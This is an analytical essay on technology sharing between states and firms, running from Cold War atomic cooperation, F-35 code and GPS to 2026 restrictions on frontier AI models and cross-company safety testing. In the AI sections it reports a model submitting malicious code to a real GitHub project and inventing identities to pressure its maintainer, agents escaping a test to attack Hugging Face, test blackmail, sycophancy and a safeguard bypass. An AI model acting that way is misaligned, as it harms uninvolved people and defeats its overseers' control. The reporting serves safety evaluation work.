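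If the United States had kept sharing everything after 1946, some of its new work would have reached two Soviet agents, an embassy official and a senior Harwell physicist. The officials who decided in January 1949 that helping Britain would not help the Soviet Union did not know about these agents. Judging by later evidence, they were too confident, and Strauss was right to worry about leaks.

But a ban on sharing with Britain was a poor defence against spies. Fuchs got his most damaging information while working inside the American project, before the Act existed, and some Americans at Los Alamos were spying too. British officials said they had invited the Americans more than once to inspect British security, but by September 1948 the Americans had not accepted. Better vetting on both sides would have addressed the danger more directly.

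The timing also suggests that spies were not the main obstacle. The United States had refused to share weapon designs for years before it knew about Fuchs, and it did not relent until Sputnik. Britain had tightened its vetting by then, but it was the new Soviet threat that changed American minds. *What's the Context?* (2020), a British government history, says that the Fuchs case did not change the fundamentals of atomic cooperation, whereas Brown says it ended any small prospect of a joint programme. Both can be right, because little cooperation remained by then. Fuchs's arrest was a good reason to suspend the 1950 talks while Britain worked out what he had given away, but it does not justify twelve years of restrictions.

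### The F-35's source code

The F-35 is a stealth fighter made by the American company Lockheed Martin. Eight other countries helped pay for its development: Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey, Canada, Australia, Denmark and Norway. In November 2009 a Pentagon official, Jon Schreiber, said that none of them would get its source code, the form of the software that programmers read and edit (Wolf, 2009, *US to withhold F-35 fighter software codes*). The software was about eight million lines long and controlled everything "from weapons integration to radar to flight dynamics", as an analyst put it in Teal Group's *U.S. to Withhold F-35 Fighter Software Code*. A country that wanted to add its own missile would therefore need American help.

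StrategyPage's *F-35 Tries To Keep Its Secrets* (2009) describes the danger as a "hostile (or competing) nation" obtaining the code. This is a commentator's explanation, not an official one. If it is right, the United States was protecting its aircraft industry as well as its pilots.

Britain objected most strongly to the United States withholding the F-35's source code. It had threatened to drop plans to buy as many as 138 of the aircraft if it could not maintain and upgrade them without American involvement. It thought a 2006 agreement with Washington had secured what it needed, but Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program* (2009) cites reports that the United States was going back on that agreement. In December 2009 Britain's defence ministry said it was still confident of getting the data it needed for "operational sovereignty", according to Reuters' *UK confident U.S. will hand over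 F-35 fighter codes*, though this was a narrower demand than the source code itself.

Britain's threat to cancel was not very credible. The US Senate was considering a defence-trade treaty that would benefit Britain far beyond this one aircraft, and a congressional source quoted in *US Guards JSF Crown Jewels* (2009) warned that rejecting the F-35 over the code would jeopardise the countries' special relationship. Other partners hardly protested. Canada said it had known it would not get the code, and Australia approved its first 14 aircraft at about the same time, according to GCAC Perspectives (2009).

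Instead of sharing the F-35's code, the United States planned a "reprogramming facility", probably at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, that would build changes into the software and send the new version to every user, according to GCAC News' *US won't share F-35 code* (2009). Britain, Australia and Canada later got a shared laboratory at Eglin where they prepare their own mission data, the files that help the aircraft recognise enemy radars and other threats. Israel, a customer but not one of the eight partners, negotiated the right to install some of its own electronics.

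All eight partners ordered the aircraft despite being refused the code, although the United States expelled Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system. No public evidence shows that a rival has obtained the code, but this is only weak evidence that the refusal prevented a leak, because a government that stole the code would keep quiet about it. Leaks could also come from contractors. In April 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data about the F-35's design and electronics from contractors' networks.

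### A deliberate error in GPS

The United States has also given outsiders a worse version of a technology instead of refusing it altogether. From 1990 it deliberately added errors to the civilian signals of GPS, its satellite navigation system, to stop enemies from using it to guide weapons. Civilian receivers were usually accurate only to within about 100 metres, while US and approved allied forces could use an accurate encrypted signal.

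Civilian users got around the deliberate error in GPS signals by using *differential GPS*. A receiver at a precisely known location calculates the error in each satellite's signal and broadcasts a correction, which nearby receivers apply to their own readings. This reduced the error to a few metres. The US Coast Guard ran such a service for ships, correcting an error that another part of the government had introduced. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, the military temporarily switched the error off because it was short of military receivers and many of its troops were using civilian ones.

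President Clinton ended the deliberate error in civilian GPS signals on 1 May 2000, and civilian receivers became up to ten times more accurate overnight. He wanted to encourage civilian and commercial use, and the military had shown that it could instead deny GPS signals to an enemy in a particular region. The error may have hindered some adversaries who were out of range of a correction signal, but by the late 1990s it mostly inconvenienced people who posed no threat. It also strengthened the European case for a separate satellite system, Galileo, which went ahead even after the error was removed.

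### How much can three cases prove?

Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and they are well known partly because the restrictions caused arguments. Successful secrecy attracts less attention. For example, the designers of the Data Encryption Standard kept a codebreaking technique secret.

A different choice of cases could also make sharing look worse. Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* describes Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that makes centrifuges for enriching uranium. Urenco supplies them to plants in the United States and France as "black boxes", so that the operators cannot learn the classified design. This resembles the F-35 arrangement. But Iran, Pakistan and North Korea all use centrifuges based on technology illicitly acquired from Urenco. Allies who develop a technology together can lose control of it even if they are careful with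 their customers.

We also cannot know what allies would have done if more had been shared. The offer of December 1949 would have come closest to testing whether an ally with full access would give up its own programme, but the talks collapsed before Britain had to choose. It is unclear from the record whether the F-35 partners accepted the refusal because the substitute was good, because they had already paid so much, or because they depended on the United States for their defence.

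Weapons also differ from software that people can copy and run. In 1946 Britain knew much of how to build a bomb, but it still needed six years, reactors and a supply of uranium to make one. A country that stole the F-35's code would still not have the aircraft, though it might learn the aircraft's weaknesses. When the software itself is what's valuable, a single leak can do much more damage, so the case for caution is stronger than it was for the bomb. But an excluded ally may also need much less time and money to build a substitute, as GPS users did, in which case the restriction will not last long.

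## Can allies rely on access that one government controls?

Allies cannot rely entirely on access that one government controls. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models for almost three weeks, and in September it reportedly asked developers to keep new models from British testers. Both restrictions ended within weeks, but only because the US government changed its mind. Britain's AI minister has warned against assuming that any arrangement is permanent.

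Companies and officials have confirmed some of these events, while others rest on the word of unnamed people.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | The US commerce secretary bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic; journalists also saw the letter |
| 26 June | Approved US organisations get Mythos 5 back | Anthropic; journalists also saw the letter |
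| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request | OpenAI |
| 30 June | The commerce secretary withdraws the order of 12 June | The secretary and Anthropic |
| July | The government takes over approval of partner lists | Two unnamed people; a White House official disputes it |
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 for US organisations only | Anthropic and AISI |
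| September | The White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until a US review | An unnamed American official and an unnamed British one |
| 12 October | AISI is testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Britain's AI minister |

### The June order

The order came after Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to unnamed sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon told administration officials about it on the evening of 11 June, two days after the launch. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. An official said the administration spent hours on 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. The letter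 from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details. It said it had seen evidence only of a narrow technique, which revealed minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report.

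Anthropic ran those tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access.

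The legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries but applied it to foreign nationals from every country. American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. This usually means sharing something like source code, but Fable's users see only its answers, not its weights. The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the government withdrew the order a week later.

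American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore it to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Lutnick withdrew all the controls. But Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when foreign members of Project Glasswing could have Mythos 5 again, so in practice their access depended on American approval even though Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give them the model.

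### From orders to requests

The government also restricted a model that was not yet on sale. OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting the model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that it had told the government who they were. The group had about 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026), and the limit lasted until July, while CAISI evaluated the model. OpenAI accepted the delay but argued that this process should not become the long-term default, partly because it kept the best tools from "global partners who need them".

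Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 because it had "Mythos-like" ability, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

In July, CNBC reported that the government would also decide who got restricted models. Two unnamed sources told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit approval for their lists of partners, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. One source linked this to Gold Eagle, a new White House clearinghouse for software flaws. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks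 Control* reports only that future releases "could" require approval.

Both accounts may be partly true, since a company may comply with a request it could legally ignore. For an ally, an informal request is in one way worse than an order, because the ally has no published decision to challenge.

In August, the White House briefed companies on the secret framework that followed President Trump's executive order on testing new models. Outsiders still could not tell whether any foreign government would count as a "trusted partner" with early access, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The EU declined to comment and Britain did not respond. Unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that the framework covers only closed models.

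### Britain loses access and regains it

AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as a first for an Anthropic model. AISI wrote in a published letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access. Minval Politika (2026), retelling a Financial Times report, says some British officials suspected, without confirmation, that the US government had asked for this restriction.

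On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI. As Stan recounts, a senior administration official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. Either American testers had finished with Astra first, or the policy was less consistent than the official claimed.

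The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon".

Google, which makes Gemini, was not one of the two companies in the September reports, so naming Gemini did not prove that AISI had regained the access it had lost. The Indian Express also notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. AISI's later test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra without its usual safeguards is better evidence that the request no longer applied, at least to OpenAI.

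Narayan credited a recent summit between King Charles, ministers and technology executives with helping secure the change. When Bloomberg asked whether it would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit. But he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models.

### What other allies were offered

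Ten days after Anthropic opened Glasswing to more organisations abroad, the June order barred all of them from Mythos 5. According to Minval Politika, the European Commission responded that security was a shared problem and that the measures should not discriminate against partners. European leaders met Amodei and other AI executives at the G7 summit that month, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss the order and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

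Unlike Britain, the EU can legally demand access to a model for testing. But its AI Act applies to models that a developer puts on the European market. If the US government keeps a model inside the United States, the EU probably can't demand access to it. The AI Office is therefore in a stronger position to demand access to Fable, which is on sale in Europe, than to a new version of Mythos that only American organisations can use.

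By late November vetted organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic's product page listed no limit by nationality. But the US government helps review new applicants for the highest tier of access, so a foreign company that wants the fewest restrictions still depends partly on US officials. In December Anthropic gave vetted US public-sector security teams their own route to Mythos 5.2 through a government section of Amazon's cloud, where they can use it on data covered by American arms-export rules, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

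### The case for putting the United States first

Most leading developers are American, so the US government is best placed to stop a dangerous release and will get much of the blame if it acts too late. It also has a duty to protect its networks, and any government would want its own hospitals and power stations to get the first chance to fix their software.

A second reason is that leaks become more likely with every organisation added. This is a fairly strong argument against giving a restricted model to hundreds of foreign companies at once, but a much weaker one against giving it to one government institute whose staff, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, work under strict non-disclosure agreements. The best-known unauthorised use of a Mythos model reportedly involved a worker at one of Anthropic's own contractors.

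The US government can also act quickly alone. In June about a day passed between Amazon's call and the shutdown, and a group of allied governments would probably have taken longer to agree. The need for speed is a good reason to give one government the final say over a release. But it is a poor reason to exclude other testers, because the US could have withdrawn Fable 5 from the public just as quickly while British testers kept their access.

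A government that acts alone can also make mistakes. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress that the June order had no interagency review and did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so an order aimed at foreigners cut off American defenders too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the order.

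### What a second tester can find

Suppose American and British testers, working independently, each have a 60% chance of finding a particular fault. The chance that at least one team finds it is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. If the British team only repeats the American tests, the chance stays close to 60%. The benefit of a second team therefore depends on how much its methods differ from the first team's.

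AISI's work on Mythos 5 shows what another tester can add. In July 2026, AISI asked the model to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project on the software-sharing site GitHub and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attack failed, according to Anthropic's account in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026).

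*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A tester who only asked the model about its intentions would have missed this. The study found similar results in other companies' models, so the work is useful well beyond Anthropic. In Anthropic's separate analysis, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the original transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

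The incident is stronger evidence for having a second tester than for giving that tester early access, because Mythos 5 had already launched in June. AISI's own test let a model reach a real target. Supporters of US priority could also cite this, but American developers had similar accidents in the same period, so it is a reason to require better security from every tester.

American officials and AISI both examined Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but it was Amazon that reported the bypass. Two government testers can still miss things, which is a reason to use a wider range of testers, including companies.

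If American testers must go first, AISI, the world's best-funded public testing body, may have to wait for a much smaller one. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint, which is far more than its American counterpart gets. This comparison understates the US government's capacity, because other US agencies also take part in reviews.

### Shared networks and substitutes

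Allies run banks, telephone networks and military systems that connect to American ones, and an attacker can get into a well-defended network through a weaker partner. According to Axios, the June order weakened US allies' cyber defences when it took effect. If a defender has two months before attackers catch up, waiting 30 days for an American review would cut that to about one month.

Exclusion could also push allies towards models that Washington does not control. RUSI cites the EU's plans for European AI tools and infrastructure, and a group including the defence company BAE Systems that intends to design a "fully sovereign" British model. Both plans were announced around the time of the June order and must have been in preparation earlier, so the order did not cause them, but it gave their supporters a strong new argument.

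Building a leading model would take years, and Britain has no major AI developer to start from. When the United States excluded Britain from its nuclear work in 1946, Britain at least had scientists who had helped to build the bomb. An excluded ally can download a Chinese open-weight model more easily than it can build its own. One such model, Kimi K3, came out on the same day as CNBC's report on partner lists, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned, "This is how you lose the AI race."

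An ally that switched to Kimi K3 would get a model weaker at cyber tasks than the latest closed ones, but no government could switch off a copy running on the ally's own computers. A weaker model may be the better choice, at least as a backup, for systems that must keep working during a dispute with Washington.

Washington could make that choice less attractive while keeping its priority. If it named AISI and similar bodies as trusted partners under its framework, they would wait at most 30 days for a model that its developer was ready to share. The government could still stop a release in an emergency, but it would have to announce and explain any decision to exclude an allied tester. Allies could then plan around a known delay instead of learning from the press that they had lost access.

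## Should competing companies share safety tools?

Competing companies should share most of their tests and auditing programs and warn one another about attacks, because an attacker who fails against one company's model can try another's. They have better reasons to hold back safety methods that also make a model more capable. Leading developers have released several safety tools, but there is little public evidence that their closest competitors use them.

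### Why help a competitor?

An accident at one company can harm others. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

Attackers also look for the weakest safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how researchers at the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities. Fable's safeguards spoiled their results, so they switched to an older Claude model and to the best model of one of Anthropic's American competitors, whose safeguards they thought were weaker.

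Some misuse involves several companies' models. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio running more than 20 dating apps, on which over 4,700 fake personas talked to at least 25,000 real people in two weeks. Claude wrote the messages, while another developer's model suggested replies for the paid workers who handled video calls. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so a developer that saw only its own part could easily have missed the fraud. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with the other developers.

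Companies that don't share also repeat one another's work. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) observes that much research on testing models' behaviour stays inside companies or comes out late, which leaves blind spots, and that no single team can explore every useful idea for a test.

A common tool would make results easier to compare. If one company reports that its model deceives users in 2% of tests and another reports 5% on different tests, a customer can't tell which model is more honest.

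### Why keep a tool back?

Some safety methods also improve a model's abilities. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017, partly as safety research, and the method later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. OpenAI (2025) says that training models to reason step by step has improved both their abilities and their safety. A company that explained how it taught its model to reason about safety rules could therefore reveal part of its general training method.

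Safety can also help sell a product. A bank will prefer a model that doesn't leak customer data, and a biologist will prefer one whose filter rarely blocks harmless questions. Anthropic spent months reducing unnecessary blocks in Fable 5's biology filter, and a competitor with a copy of the filter could skip that work.

A shared tool can also help a competitor train its model. For example, the competitor can use a program that scores answers for honesty and train its model on those scores. That might make the model more honest, or only better at getting high scores from that program.

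These objections are strongest for training methods and finished filters. They are much weaker for a test program, which reveals little about how its developer trains models, and weaker still for a warning about a particular attack. The commercial objection may be a legitimate business reason for secrecy, but companies shouldn't present it as a safety reason.

### What companies have released

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing program, in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation to test, such as an employee asking for help with fraud. An "auditor" model plays the other people and systems involved while the model under test responds, and a "judge" model scores the transcript for bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios in January. A later version can test a model with its real standing instructions and surrounding software, because a model that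 recognises a test may behave differently.

In May 2026 Anthropic handed development of Petri, its AI testing tool, to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that makes evaluation software (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic wanted other companies to see Petri's results as neutral. This was sensible, since a developer might reasonably object to having its models tested with a competitor's tool.

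Anthropic reports that AISI made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research, but names no competing developer that uses it. Competitors have adopted other Anthropic software. In 2025, OpenAI and Google began supporting its Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to other programs, months before Anthropic donated it to the Linux Foundation. They had a commercial reason, because their customers wanted those connections. Customers put much less pressure on developers to use the same audit as their competitors.

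OpenAI released *gpt-oss-safeguard*, a pair of open-weight models for classifying content, in October 2025. A user supplies a written policy and a piece of text, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy, so the user can change the rules without retraining the model. The licence permits commercial use, so a competitor could build the models into a product. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can do better, and that the safeguard models may be too slow and expensive to check all of a service's traffic. Meta and Google had already released open-weight safeguard models, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma.

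Free, downloadable safety filters are probably most useful to small companies and websites that can't afford to build their own. Anthropic and OpenAI train their own filters, and attackers can practise on any filter they can download. But nobody has to report using free software, so the lack of public evidence that competitors use these filters doesn't show that they don't.

The Frontier Model Forum's members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models or safeguards, threats such as unauthorised access, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The information they share is confidential, so outsiders can't judge how well the agreement works.

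### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They tested models already on sale, through the ordinary developer interface, and each company relaxed some of the external filters on its own models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They exchanged results before publishing them on 27 August.

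Anthropic used an early relative of Petri to hold about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Bowman and colleagues found no model "egregiously misaligned", and o3 often did as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with serious harm, including planning terrorist attacks, often after a simple request. All the models except o3 showed some *sycophancy*, meaning they agreed with or flattered users too readily. But o3 also refused harmless requests most often, in about 4% of a set of extreme cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

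In a separate test, models had an opportunity to blackmail someone in a fictional company. o3 did so in 9% of attempts and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to modify the test for these two models, so their figures can't be compared with the other models'.

OpenAI found that the Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when users tried to override them. On questions designed to reveal invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers. In automatic grading of answers to 60 forbidden questions, each asked in about 20 ways, Claude scored as easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI's staff read the answers and concluded that most of the difference came from grading mistakes, because the grader sometimes failed to recognise a polite refusal.

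The exercise also showed how hard it is to use one company's tools on another's models. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with the software's tools in about 6% of transcripts. Claude models were more successful at secretly carrying out a harmful task, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of that gap to the same kind of software problem. A common tool therefore makes results comparable only if it works equally well with every model.

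Both companies considered the exercise useful. OpenAI wanted more standard test software and thought government testers could help provide it. Bowman and colleagues expected such close coordination to remain a small part of their work, because it takes a lot of organising and testers don't know the other company's models well. They thought that publishing tests would let more people do the testing.

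Anthropic soon withdrew OpenAI's special access after a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. TechCrunch reported instead that the ban applied to a different OpenAI team, and an OpenAI co-founder told the publication that the dispute was unrelated to the safety tests. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products, so a commercial dispute could threaten joint safety testing even if the tests didn't cause it.

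In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models without keeping each other's data, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models*. Rai (2026) stresses in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that the deal was unfinished and its terms could change. As described, it would leave out unreleased models, which both companies already show to METR, but it would give safety testers a right to access that doesn't depend on goodwill.

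### Why distillation makes companies cautious

A ban on keeping data would address the fear that a competitor with test access could train its own model on the tested model's answers, a technique called distillation. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor that distils another company's model without permission can gain much of that model's ability for a fraction of the cost.

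In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies and published counts for five.

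| Company | Exchanges counted by Anthropic | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The exchanges total about 190 million, and Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of them. DeepSeek's total is less than a tenth of Alibaba's, but it covers a shorter period. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, roughly half of Alibaba's average.

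The counts measure traffic, which is only a rough guide to how much each company learned. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot saved at least some of the answers for training. According to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called the earlier gains "meaningful", but the company could not measure them precisely.

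In July, before Anthropic's September report, Moonshot denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model, and credited original changes to the model's design instead. The denial doesn't settle whether Moonshot collected Claude's answers. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it published its February story. Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims* quotes Tian Feng, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress and pointed out that distillation is common throughout the industry. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused of buying other people's exchanges with Claude.

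Anthropic has an interest too. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that the company has consistently supported export restrictions on China. Its figures are detailed enough to take seriously, but they come from one side, and outsiders can't examine the account data behind its claims.

Anthropic argues that distillation is dangerous as well as unfair, because the copy lacks the original's safeguards. The copy does lack the original's filters, which run separately from the model and can't be passed on through its answers. Anthropic also claims, citing its own research, that a copied model can gain dangerous abilities even when few of the exchanges it is trained on concern biology or hacking. An independent test of that claim would help separate the safety reason for restricting access from the commercial one.

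Countermeasures include classifiers to detect organised copying, identity checks, and showing users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. They seem to have had some effect. In November Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Z.ai had missed its planned date for GLM-5.5 partly because of such safeguards, and that they had also slowed Moonshot (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). A new American rule on overseas computing took effect only on 19 November, so it probably doesn't explain why GLM-5.5 was already late, though it may delay the model further.

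One of the same sources said Moonshot had turned to Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy. If so, all four companies would benefit from sharing signs of copying, even though they compete.

### How the restrictions affect honest researchers

Hiding a model's reasoning also hides evidence from safety testers. In the 2025 exercise, Anthropic could not run any test that needed the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. METR gets such reasoning from developers under special agreements, but a university researcher with an ordinary account does not.

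Since Fable 5.1, Anthropic has also stopped new accounts from changing the earlier part of a conversation while keeping the reasoning that followed it. This blocks a common way to extract the reasoning. It probably also blocks a useful experiment, in which a researcher changes one earlier detail to see whether the model behaves differently.

Large safety tests can look like copying. A researcher who ran Anthropic's 2025 conversations independently would send a model tens of thousands of automated messages, many asking for help with crimes. A system that looks for irregular activity might well flag the account. Identity checks would clear some honest researchers but not those in China, Russia or Iran, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

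Developers could reduce these drawbacks by registering researchers and letting them run large tests and read models' full reasoning if they promise not to train on it. OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a similar promise for themselves. It would be unfair if two competitors got better conditions for safety research than independent researchers.

### What competition law allows

Competition law also gives companies reason to be cautious about working together. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal whatever their purpose. For most other cooperation, they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. EU and British law make a similar distinction.

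Companies can break the law even when they cooperate on a good cause. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of their other technical cooperation, such as standardizing the filler neck for the cleaning fluid. AI companies could similarly agree on a common safety test, but they would run a serious legal risk by agreeing not to exceed a certain level of safety.

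| Exchange between competitors | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|
| An agreed limit on training or releases | High, because it may limit output |
| Future prices, launch dates or spending plans | High, because it helps companies coordinate |
| An agreement not to offer better safeguards | High, because it ends competition on safety |
| A common test | Low, if others can take part and use it |
| A warning about an attack | Low, if it leaves out commercial plans |
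| Open-source safety software | Low, because everyone gets it |

Existing guidance supports the lower half of the table, although none of it was written for AI safety. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission advised that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threats was unlikely to break competition law. The EU's 2023 guidelines treat standards favourably if anyone affected can take part in setting them, the process is transparent, adoption is voluntary and everyone can use the result on fair terms. Britain issued similar guidance that year. But in December 2024 the two US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which left companies with less guidance. A company that is unsure can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan.

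In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that lawyers had warned that coordination could count as limiting output, and that Amodei suggested an antitrust exemption. Lehane thought the companies didn't need one, but he and Amodei may have had different plans in mind. Amodei wanted the industry to slow down, while Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* reports that the talks seemed to be about safety cooperation. An exemption matters much more for an agreed slowdown than for a shared test.

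US senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption. According to Asianet Newsable, it would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. That would remove doubts about whether companies may share such warnings, but nothing in the reported list would permit a joint slowdown.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, argues that the leading companies' calls for stricter safety could protect their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are planning a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. They could answer much of Gomez's objection, and reduce their own legal risk, by giving smaller developers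 a vote on the standards and making the tests free to use.

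## Why did the United States share nuclear locks with some rivals only?

Rival states have faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union about coded locks that stop people from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. From 1994 it exchanged more advanced know-how with Russia, but it refused to help China and Pakistan with such locks. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the later locks were too complex to share unless engineers from both countries already worked together. He is probably right, but in China's case politics largely decided whether the engineers could work together.

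### How the locks work

A *permissive action link*, or PAL, is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. The troops who hold the weapon cannot arm it until someone higher up sends them the code.

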